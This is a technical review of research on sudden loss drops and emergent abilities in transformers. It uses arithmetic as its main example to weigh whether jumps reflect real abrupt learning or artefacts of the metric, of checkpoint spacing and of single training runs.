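Their main example is the induction circuit. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation, and this one continues repeated text. One attention head passes each token's identity to the position after it. A second head uses this to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and predicts that token. If the surname Dursley has already appeared as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the circuit predicts "urs" after the next "D".

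On random tokens with one repeated stretch, neither head improves the predictions without the other. Neither should therefore get any training signal until the other exists, yet models learn this task. (Nanda and Lieberum hadn't checked that their model used exactly this circuit, though a single head can't do the job alone.)

An addition digit poses a similar problem. To predict the tens digit, a model has to attend to both operands' tens digits and add them modulo 10. Neither digit alone gives any information about the answer, and attending to both doesn't help until later weights can add them.

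Nanda and Lieberum considered three ways a circuit could start to form. Its parts might each be useful for something else first, as in evolution. The weights might drift into a working arrangement by chance. Or the random starting weights might already contain a faint version of the circuit, which training then strengthens. They thought the third was most likely. For example, a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens already passes on a little information about the previous token.

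Once every part works slightly, improving any one makes the others more useful. Their gradients grow together, so learning speeds up until little loss remains.

A toy calculation, which is not from the post, illustrates the argument. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of the strengths of its parts, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from the target. With two parts *a* and *b*, the gradient on *a* is proportional to *b*(1 − *ab*), which is tiny while *b* is tiny. In the table, every circuit starts with an output of one millionth and parts of equal strength. One unit of time is how long a single-part circuit takes to close about 63% of the gap to the target.

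| Parts in the circuit | Time to reach 10% of the target | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about as long in all three cases, but the wait before it changes. A rise lasting two units looks sudden after a wait of 98. If training works like this, a loss drop is sudden mainly in comparison with the plateau before it.

The argument fits plain gradient descent better than the optimisers that most of these experiments use. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a small but steady gradient still moves the weight at nearly full speed. Small gradients would slow Adam down only where they are small compared with the variation between batches.

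The parts of a circuit also don't always form together. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided the training of a two-layer language model into stages, using an estimate of how freely its weights can change without raising the loss. Heads that attend to the previous token began forming in one stage, and induction heads followed in the next. This order fits the evolutionary explanation because the model trained on ordinary text, where, unlike in the random-token task, knowing the previous token helps by itself.

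### What a model does during the plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, by Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu, looks for changes inside models while the loss is flat. Its main task is a moving-window sum, in which the model reads 16 numbers from 1 to 16, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model had one layer with one attention head and trained on 256 new sequences at every step. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights summing to 1, because earlier researchers had attributed plateaus to it. The loss still stayed flat and then fell sharply. This was not grokking, because the model had no fixed training set to memorise. The same happened with softmax, though the plateau was longer, and with plain stochastic gradient descent in place of Adam.

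During the plateau, the model had already learned to copy the first number, the easiest of the 16 outputs. Its other outputs were mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps, some 80% of output tokens were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. Its internal representations of the different output positions, excluding the first, had also become nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1).

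Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the model's attention that went to the inputs each output needs. This share rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

They then changed the attention directly to test whether it caused the delay. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start made the model learn faster and kept the peak similarity to about 0.6, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 greatly prolonged the plateau. The plateau largely disappeared when they gave a new model the finished model's embeddings and attention weights, froze them, and trained only the remaining layers.

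Training the rest of the model with either the finished embeddings or the finished feed-forward layer frozen in place still left a significant plateau. If the parts of the circuit were slow to learn only because each needed the others, supplying either one should have shortened the plateau. The results suggest that the slow part is learning to find the right inputs, even when the layers that would use them are already trained. Nanda and Lieberum's idea could still apply within the attention layer, whose output multiplies together four learned matrices, two that determine where to attend and two that determine what to pass on. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

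Gopalani and Hu repeated the measurements on sums of two numbers with up to four digits, using reversed output. The partial solution during the plateau was the leading digit. The loss again fell abruptly, and the repetition, similar representations and early progress in attention also reappeared. If the other four digits were still at chance, the model would have gotten about 28% of digits right and about one whole sum in 10,000. Gopalani and Hu plotted the accuracy of the leading digit but not separate curves for the other four, so we can't tell from their addition run whether the losses on those digits dropped together.

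Some of the same signs appear early in language model training. In four Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These models had no single optimal attention pattern to compare with, so this part of the study shows only that the signs are common.

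### One drop per output bit

A task with separate answers and a known attention pattern gives a cleaner test. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to turn 16 random bits into 16 new ones. Each output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of three input bits, like the units digit of a sum of three numbers in base 2. The positions of those three bits stay fixed throughout a run. Knowing two of them gives no information about the output, so a model that attends to only two cannot get below the chance loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

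The total loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the loss for each output bit and found that each drop in the total came from the model abruptly learning one bit. Models trained with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times, much as the order of the digit drops varied in Nanda and Lieberum's addition model.

They examined one drop in detail. At step 2,500, two attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the input. By step 3,000, the loss on one output bit had fallen to zero, and the two heads together had focused on the inputs needed to compute that bit. The drop took at most 500 steps. They don't give the same breakdown for the other 15 bits, so the match between drops and heads is established only for this bit, though it is likely for the rest.

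Like Gopalani and Hu, they intervened on attention, raising every head's scores for the correct inputs before the softmax. The model then learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version, in which each output depends on eight bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the raised scores learned the task in under 1,000. Adding bits modulo 2 is therefore easy to learn once the model attends to the right bits.

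The number of possible patterns may explain part of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. Models had the most trouble when each output depended on about half the input bits, and learned more easily when it depended on very few or nearly all of them. Longer inputs also seem to make learning harder, regardless of the number of patterns. With 32 input bits, there are only 496 ways to choose two, yet almost every model failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

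Results from a second task support this. Each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, so the attention pattern stays simple at any length. The plateau still grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With the attention boost, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. Quirke and colleagues' addition models also took longer to learn longer sums. Longer sums have more inputs to search through, but also more digits and longer cascades to learn, so attention may be only part of the reason.

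### Jumps in the probability of a single token

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which were trained on ordinary text. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, and more often at the very beginning. Baherwani and colleagues gave each checkpoint a prompt with one correct next token, such as the last token of a repeated string, and recorded the probability of that token. This probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

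They copied the attention patterns of selected heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Copying the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the jump. Some recovery is expected, because they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The overlap between the heads chosen for different copying prompts is better evidence that these heads matter. It averaged 0.23 in the largest model, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads.

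Baherwani and colleagues present jumps in the probability of a correct token, a continuous measure, as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that emergence comes from discontinuous metrics. But probability can also make steady progress look sudden, because it is the exponential of minus the loss. If the loss on a token fell in a straight line from 10 to 0, the probability would stay below 2% for the first 60% of the way and pass 50% only in the last 7%. A plot of the loss on the same token would show how much of the jump comes from this conversion.

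Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can't show whether a probability rose suddenly or gradually between them, even though that interval is only 0.7% of training. The probabilities for single prompts also jumped at different times, even when the prompts tested the same skill, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more smoothly than the probability for any one of them.

### A jump over the number of examples

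Addition accuracy can also rise abruptly as the number of training examples grows. Lee and colleagues compared this with matrix completion, the problem of filling in a partly hidden table. In their table, each row stands for a first number, each column for a second number, and each cell holds their sum. The table has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two patterns, the column numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) and a constant.

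Rank 2 strongly constrains the missing cells. In any three rows and three columns of an addition table, eight known cells determine the ninth. Each new cell can then help determine others. With few known cells, this process soon stops, but above a certain number it spreads through the whole table, so the chance of filling in everything rises steeply.

For numbers up to 100, Lee and colleagues gave a transformer and a completion algorithm the same random cells. Both began to get nearly every answer right at about 1,500 examples, or 15% of the table.

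The horizontal axis of this comparison is the amount of data, not training time. A sharp rise means a certain number of examples is enough to determine the answers. It can't explain why one digit's loss drops at a particular training step.

Matrix completion doesn't explain well what the transformer does, either. It can't fill in a row that has no known cells. But when Lee and colleagues removed 500 numbers from the training data for three-digit addition, a model with reversed output still got essentially every sum involving them right. When they instead excluded operands with a 5 in the units place, the model got 66% of the sums with such operands right. They conclude that the transformer learns by a fundamentally different mechanism.

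The difference is even clearer in Nanda and colleagues' run with 700 examples. Completing a table of five-digit sums would take at least 100,000 examples, one for each row, yet their model learned to generalise from 700. A model that works digit by digit has far less to learn. The agreement at 1,500 examples could therefore be partly a coincidence.

### Many small drops in one smooth curve

Large language models usually have smooth total loss curves, but Nanda and Lieberum conjectured that they still learn in sudden steps. A large model would form many circuits, each with its own short drop in loss, and the sum of many small drops at different times would look smooth. They had seen something like this on a small scale in a task with ten simple rules, where each rule produced its own drop.

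Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used a similar idea to model how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. They call the separate skills quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes the model's hypotheses: networks learn discrete skills that reduce the loss, they learn the more useful skills first, and how often the data require each skill falls as a power law.

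The total loss can look smooth even if the model learns each skill suddenly. Suppose every unlearned skill adds the same extra loss whenever a problem needs it, and problems need the *k*th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². Once the model has learned the *n* most common skills, the remaining extra loss is proportional to the sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* greater than *n*, which is close to 1/*n*. After 10 skills, 5.8% of the original extra loss remains, after 100 skills 0.6%, and after 1,000 skills 0.06%. On logarithmic axes, these points lie on an almost straight line. The first skill removes 61% of the extra loss, but the 101st removes only 1% of what is left, so its step is too small to see in the total.

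Addition doesn't have this distribution. Each extra column that a model checks for a carry matters a tenth as often as the one before, so each step removes about 90% of the remaining loss, and the steps don't shrink on a logarithmic scale. Ranking skills by frequency predicts that a model learns short carry cascades before long ones, as Carlsmith saw. It doesn't predict the order in which a model learns the digits, because every problem uses every digit position.

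Michaud and colleagues used gradients to sort the behaviour of real language models into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law their theory requires. The power law could also come from differences in how hard skills are to find. In the semantic landscape model, an exponential distribution of barriers to finding skills leads to a power-law distribution of waiting times. Under either account, separate steps can combine into a smooth curve, so a smooth curve alone isn't enough to tell which account is right, or whether there are any steps at all.

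### Searching for hidden drops in three-digit addition

Testing the conjecture requires splitting the total loss into parts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this on an addition model, where they knew which skills to expect. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers and tracked the loss on 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 test problems.

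Grouping digits by the shape of their loss curves largely sorted them by their place in the answer, as one would expect since each digit's loss drops separately. It didn't separate digits that receive a carry from digits that don't. In the group with the most carries, 51.4% of the digits received one, which is about the rate in random problems for every place above the units.

The carry subtasks may explain this. Until a model can detect carries, the lowest loss it can reach on a digit is the same with or without an incoming carry, and both losses fall once it can. The shape of a digit's loss curve is therefore a poor guide to whether that digit needed a carry.

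To get past this, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a method they call POLCA, which splits each change in loss among directions in the space of the model's weights. Every 200 steps, they added one direction in which the loss curved strongly, for a total of 50. For each digit and direction, they estimated how much the loss changed because the weights moved that way. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped the digits again, one direction at a time.

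| What they grouped the digits by | Largest share of carries in any group | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| Loss split by individual weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 0.973 | 0.355 |

One of the two leading directions isolated the leading digit of the answer, and the other gave a group of digits, 90% of which received a carry. Training contained a separate carry component that was not visible in the ordinary loss curves.

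The figure of 0.973 is slightly inflated because it is the best result among many groups. Grouping by dozens of directions gives more chances of an unusually pure group than grouping once by total loss. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also excluded the digits whose estimated loss went up, on average nearly half of the digits. But splitting the loss by individual weights should also give many chances of a pure group, and it reached only 0.792.

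It is less clear whether the hidden changes were sudden. The paper placed a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most sharply upward, and counted it as hidden if that point came, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. Even a gentle curve has such a point, and for a falling loss it marks the end of the drop. The 35.5% therefore measures how often the sharpest bend comes late, not how sharp it is. A sudden drop in loss along one direction may also coincide with a rise along another, in which case the model's answers needn't change suddenly.

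Kangaslahti and colleagues did the same with a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. For some of these groups, the split-up loss changed suddenly while the ordinary loss stayed smooth. These results have the same limits, and there is no known list of skills to check them against.

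### Which jumps the metric can't explain

The average of several losses can't fall faster than the fastest-falling one. So a steep drop in the total loss means that at least one part of it fell steeply, but a smooth total can come from either gradual learning or many staggered drops. Exact match can rise faster than any single digit's accuracy because it is a product of digit accuracies, so a steep rise in exact match doesn't mean that any digit's accuracy rose steeply.

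| Observation | Measure | Could the measure produce the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit drops in Nanda and Lieberum's addition model | Loss on each digit | No |
| Drop after the plateau, Gopalani and Hu | Loss averaged over tokens | No |
| One drop per output bit, Baherwani and colleagues | Loss on each bit | No |
| Jumps in Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues | Probability of one token | Partly, because probability compresses early progress |
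| Jump with more examples, Lee and colleagues | Accuracy on whole sums | Yes, at least in part |
| Hidden carry component, Kangaslahti and colleagues | Loss assigned to one direction | Unclear, because the test doesn't measure sharpness |

The first three rows give the strongest evidence of sudden learning. They come from small models on artificial tasks, and only the first row and part of the second involve addition.

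In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the share of attention on the correct inputs rose steadily, so the model's internal state did progress smoothly. Tracking that share could help researchers predict a drop in loss before it happens, but it doesn't measure how good the answers are. The model's predictions for most outputs were still poor during the plateau, and then improved quickly.

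## The same argument about model size: are emergent abilities an effect of the metric?

The experiments so far mostly followed single models through training. Wei and colleagues' 2022 claim about emergent abilities is instead based on comparing finished models of different sizes, with arithmetic among the main examples.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected published results for models that had not been trained specifically on the test tasks. Most of the results came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. On some tasks, scores stayed at zero or at guessing level as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose steeply.

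### The arithmetic examples of 2022

One of these tasks, from the BIG-Bench collection of more than 200 tests, combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers. None of GPT-3's eight sizes fell between 13 billion and 175 billion, so the threshold for these longer problems could be anywhere in that 13-fold range.

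The threshold also depends on how a model was built and trained. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM did better than random guessing with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data and from splitting numbers into single digits.

Whether arithmetic counts as emergent also depends on the exact task. The paper's appendix lists "modified arithmetic" as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, but puts several "simple arithmetic" tasks among those that improved smoothly. It lists plain "arithmetic" separately, with a note that the ability emerged at one billion parameters. Two of the paper's authors sorted the tasks by hand and were surprised that relatively few arithmetic tasks counted as emergent.

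The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats results from Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

### A power law raised to the length of the answer

Schaeffer and colleagues set out to show that smooth progress could produce curves like these. They start from scaling laws, the observation that a network's loss on new data falls smoothly as the network grows. They assume that the loss per answer token follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

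loss per token = (*N* / *c*)^α

Here *c* is a constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as *N* grows. The probability of a correct token is exp(−loss). If errors on different tokens are independent, an answer of *L* tokens gives:

exact match ≈ exp(−*L* × (*N* / *c*)^α)

token edit distance ≈ *L* × (1 − exp(−(*N* / *c*)^α))

The table uses made-up values, with α = −0.5, *c* = 1 billion and answers of five tokens.

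| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

From 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the edit distance falls by a third, while exact match rises only slightly above zero. Most of the rise in exact match comes in larger models.

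In this model, longer answers delay the rise in exact match without making it steeper on a logarithmic size axis, because multiplying the loss by *L* has the same effect as making *c* larger. With the values in the table, the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to models 25 times as large. All-or-nothing scoring therefore lengthens the flat stretch, while the steepness of the rise depends on α. For exact match to go from 10% to 90%, the model has to grow about 480-fold if α is −0.5 and 22-fold if α is −1, whatever the length of the answer.

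If we treat accuracy as the probability of a correct answer, the three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to whole-answer losses of 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. These imply an exponent of about −0.8 between the two smaller models and −0.9 between the two larger ones. A single smooth power law can therefore roughly reproduce the jump in accuracy, although three points are a weak test of any formula. But the exponent is steep, and the loss on the task would have to fall nearly eightfold for every tenfold increase in size. Ordinary scaling laws don't predict progress that fast, because they describe the loss on general text, which falls far more slowly.

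### The tests on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models they could query through OpenAI's interface in March 2023. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples, then asked it either to multiply two two-digit numbers or to add two four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance.

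Exact match showed the late jump when the correct answer had four or five digits, while token edit distance improved much more steadily. Berti and colleagues object that the edit distance curves are also irregular for some answer lengths, and that the comparison with the mathematical model was made by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

Some of the steady improvement may have nothing to do with addition. Suppose the correct sum has five digits. A model that outputs nothing has an edit distance of 5 if each digit is one token. (GPT-3's tokens often contain several digits, so the real figures would differ.) The sum of two four-digit numbers can't exceed 19,998, so a five-digit answer always starts with 1. A model that outputs a 1 followed by four random digits has an average edit distance of at most 3.6. Learning only the answer's length and first digit therefore reduces the edit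 distance by at least 1.4 on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues then generated more test problems, though they don't state how many, to measure the low accuracies of the smaller models. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, which is good evidence that models could score zero on small tests and still have some ability. On a logarithmic scale, accuracy rose fairly steadily with model size.

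A straight line on a logarithmic plot doesn't show that each digit improved gradually. The points would also form a straight line if each larger model had learned one more digit in a single sudden step.

Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted that accuracy would fall geometrically as answers got longer, and found that it roughly did. But the sum of two four-digit numbers has either four or five digits, and with only two lengths, any drop fits a geometric decline. The addition results therefore can't be used to test the assumption that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false.

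### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

For models they couldn't query, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results. They found that only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics appeared in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. Two of the four, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

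The 92% is suggestive, but if most BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metric had no effect. A better measure would be the share of curves that jump under each metric, ideally on the same tasks.

They also used an "emergence score" from the BIG-Bench project, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, for an emergence score of 8.5. If the models had instead scored 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90%, the emergence score would be 850. Most of that hundredfold difference comes from the smaller early gains, because the last step is 70 points in the first case and about 85 in the second. A metric that reveals small early gains can therefore greatly lower the emergence score while leaving the final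 jump almost intact.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some curves will look emergent by chance because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families give 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to apply.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image models. Small convolutional networks of increasing size got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits, but the improvement looked sudden when a success required classifying a whole group of digits correctly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps seen in language models. They call the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but also write that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models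 cannot have them.

### Credit for a wrong sum

One can object that people who ask for a sum want the right one, so exact match is the measure that matters and a smoother curve is beside the point. Any scheme for partial credit is also somewhat arbitrary. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 = 9724 is only one edit away from the right answer but is off by 7,000. Edit distance can also be too harsh. An answer of 9999 to 4237 + 5763 = 10000 is off by one but needs five edits, as many as a blank answer.

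These objections are fair if the question is whether a model is useful for arithmetic. A model may become useful suddenly even if it improved gradually. But the dispute over emergence is about why the curve jumps, and to explain that, it helps to know how the wrong answers changed.

Numerical error and digit errors measure different things, and neither is the only valid measure of partial skill. An advantage of counting correct digits when studying learning is that training also scores each token separately. The loss on each answer token would have been better still, because it has no threshold.

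### Jumps under other measures

In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that scoring long answers by exact match might make steady improvement look like emergence. They argued that this could be at best an incomplete explanation, because classification tasks with no long answers also showed jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the usual score for those tasks, multiple-choice grade, also applies a threshold.

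Wei and colleagues also re-scored three text-generation tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare an answer with a reference text and give credit for partial matches. The jumps remained under every metric. According to Berti and colleagues, modified arithmetic was one of the affected tasks. But this is weaker evidence for arithmetic than it seems, because BLEU and ROUGE give credit for matching words, and a sum is a single word. If the answer is 9724, they score 9723 no higher than 5.

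Their test with cross-entropy is more informative. On six tasks where LaMDA's abilities had seemed to emerge, the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was close to random, which supports the idea of hidden progress. On the three text-generation tasks, including modified arithmetic, Wei and colleagues also saw an "elbow" in the loss at the size where exact match began to rise sharply. If the elbow means the loss began to fall faster, a single power law can't account for it, because a power-law loss plotted against the logarithm of model size falls fastest for the smallest models and then flattens out.

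Loss can also fall early for reasons other than learning arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, a model that assigns equal probability to every token has a loss of 11.1 per token. If each digit is one token, a model that has learned only to write random digits has a loss of 2.3, which is four-fifths lower, but it still can't add. Loss is evidence of arithmetic only once it falls below this chance level for digits.

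### Thresholds in continuous scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options. Lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model uses the question.

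Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappear. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's group divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, and the smaller models' smooth improvement was not progress on the questions.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as pre-training loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. For the two exams, they also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the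 threshold remained under both.

They found that performance began improving late and then rose gradually. They didn't apply continuous measures to the word problems, so their study provides no direct evidence about arithmetic. But it contradicts the broad claim that thresholds always disappear under a continuous measure.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 openly available models on BIG-Bench arithmetic problems. Accuracy began to rise sharply at about 6 × 10²² training operations, between the thresholds that Wei and colleagues gave for GPT-3 and LaMDA. Wu and Lo then used two continuous scores based on the probability of the correct answer. The sharp rise remained when the score compared this probability only with those of the other answer options, but disappeared when the score used the raw probability.

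The relative score followed accuracy more closely. The raw score also rises when a model puts more of its probability on the listed options, even if it can't yet tell which is correct. Both scores are continuous, so whether a jump appears here depends on what the score compares the answer with, not just on whether it is continuous.

Wu and Lo also split the questions by difficulty. As models grew towards the threshold, they got better and then worse at the easiest questions, and worse and then better at the hardest. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The grouping may exaggerate this effect, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how the models below the threshold performed. If those models became more confident without becoming more accurate, sorting the questions by how well the models did would produce an improving group and a worsening group that cancel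 out.

### One training run per size

Most size comparisons use a single trained model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study of this problem by Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Shattered Compositionality*). The researchers trained between 200 and 250 small transformers at each scale on counting and on addition with reversed output. At some scales, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, as did the average accuracy of the successful runs.

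The researchers saw the same split when they reset part of the weights of two Qwen2.5 language models and continued training them with 80 seeds on a mixture of web news and exam questions. The split was still visible in a continuous per-token loss, so a single run can jump for reasons unrelated to the metric, while the average over many runs rises gradually.

Training only one model at each size can be misleading. Suppose the chance of success is 5%, 30%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes. With one run per size, there is an 82% chance of getting only failures up to some size and only successes after it. The plot would show a clean threshold, but repeating the experiment could move it.

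The digit-level results suggest one way such a split could arise. A run that hasn't learned its last ordinary digit gets about 10% of sums right, while a run that has learned it gets nearly all of them right. If training stops at a fixed step and the last loss drop comes earlier in some seeds than in others, few runs will end up between those two accuracies. Judging by Berti and colleagues' summary, the study of seeds didn't test this explanation.

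### From training steps to model sizes

Some findings from the training of small models should also hold across model sizes, because the product rule and the limits of small test sets apply to any collection of models.

Du and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the two axes are related. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens while training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and plotted test performance against pre-training loss. The points from all three models fell on the same curve, and smaller models trained on different amounts of data mostly followed it too. A small model trained for longer therefore performed about as well as a larger model with the same loss.

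This held for models with the same training data, tokeniser and architecture. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with equal loss on text performed very differently on later tasks, after a shift in the data. They also cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of made-up biographies into a large collection of web text. Whether a model learned the biographies depended sharply on its size and the share of biographies in the mixture, and the transitions remained when the researchers measured validation loss. Arithmetic may work the same way, since worked sums are a small part of ordinary text.

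The abrupt loss drops during training imply abrupt improvement with model size only under a further assumption about how size affects when a digit is learned. Suppose the time before a digit's loss drops is inversely proportional to the square root of model size, and the drop lasts a tenth as long as the wait. If all models train for the same number of steps, one model may finish training just as its drop begins, while a model only 21% larger would have completed the drop. Abrupt learning over training steps would then produce an abrupt rise over model size, and changing the metric couldn't remove it.

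Evidence from small models suggests a more complicated relationship. The larger models in *Shattered Compositionality* learned the digits more slowly. Adding a second layer let Quirke and Barez's addition model overcome its limit on carry cascades, but adding attention heads did not, so the benefit of a larger model depends on which part of it grows.

The tasks differ too. The small models were trained on little except correctly solved problems. GPT-3 was trained on general text that included some sums, and at test time it had to work out the task from two examples. Its score therefore combines skill at arithmetic with skill at following a pattern in the prompt. Berti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues of four model families, in which nearly all signs of emergence disappeared when the prompt contained no examples.

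The biggest practical difference between tracking a model through training and comparing models of different sizes is the number of measurements. Researchers can record a small model's loss at thousands of training steps, but the 2023 test used only four GPT-3 models. From smallest to largest, the increases in size are 3.7-fold, 5.2-fold and 26-fold, and the jump in four-digit addition falls in the last. With no measurements inside that 26-fold gap, a rise spread evenly across it would look the same as one that happened within a 21% increase in size. The same is true of edit distance, so a smooth line through four edit-distance scores can't rule out a sudden change between two of them.

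### Forecasting the last digit

Schaeffer and colleagues call the edit-distance curves predictable, but they didn't test a prediction. They could have fitted a curve to the three smaller models and used it to forecast the largest model's edit distance, which would have been easier than forecasting its exact-match accuracy.

Suppose a family of models solves addition problems with five-digit answers. Every model knows that the leading digit is 1, and each larger model learns one more of the other four digits.

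| Digits left to learn | Expected wrong digits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls along a straight line across the first four models, and extending that line gives zero errors for the fifth. But that forecast is right only if the last digit takes no more growth to learn than the others did. If it takes ten times as much, exact match will stay at 10% until the models are much larger.

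Real training runs stall like this. The units digit stalled with two of Zhao and colleagues' position encodings, and the middle digits stalled in Bai and colleagues' multiplication model. In both cases, a forecast based on the earlier improvement in average digit accuracy would have been wrong.

Predicting exact match requires the accuracy of each digit separately and some way to estimate when the slowest one will improve. The warning sign is a digit stuck at its chance level, which an average hides. The published edit-distance curves for GPT-3 combine all positions, so they can't show whether any digit is stuck.

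Wu and Lo tried to forecast accuracy. They fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two to predict the accuracy of the larger models. On arithmetic, this captured the acceleration better than a standard S-shaped curve. A simpler version of their method, based only on the hard questions, did worse than the S-shaped curve on the same task. Their test was also easier than a real forecast, because they located the threshold from the full accuracy curve, including the models they were trying to predict, and chose the shapes of their fitted curves after seeing the general pattern.

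### How the dispute stands in 2026

The GPT-3 results describe models from 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest. The thresholds of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters are specific to that family's data and training. But the carry errors that Baeumel and colleagues reported in 2025 suggest that later models haven't necessarily mastered the underlying skill.

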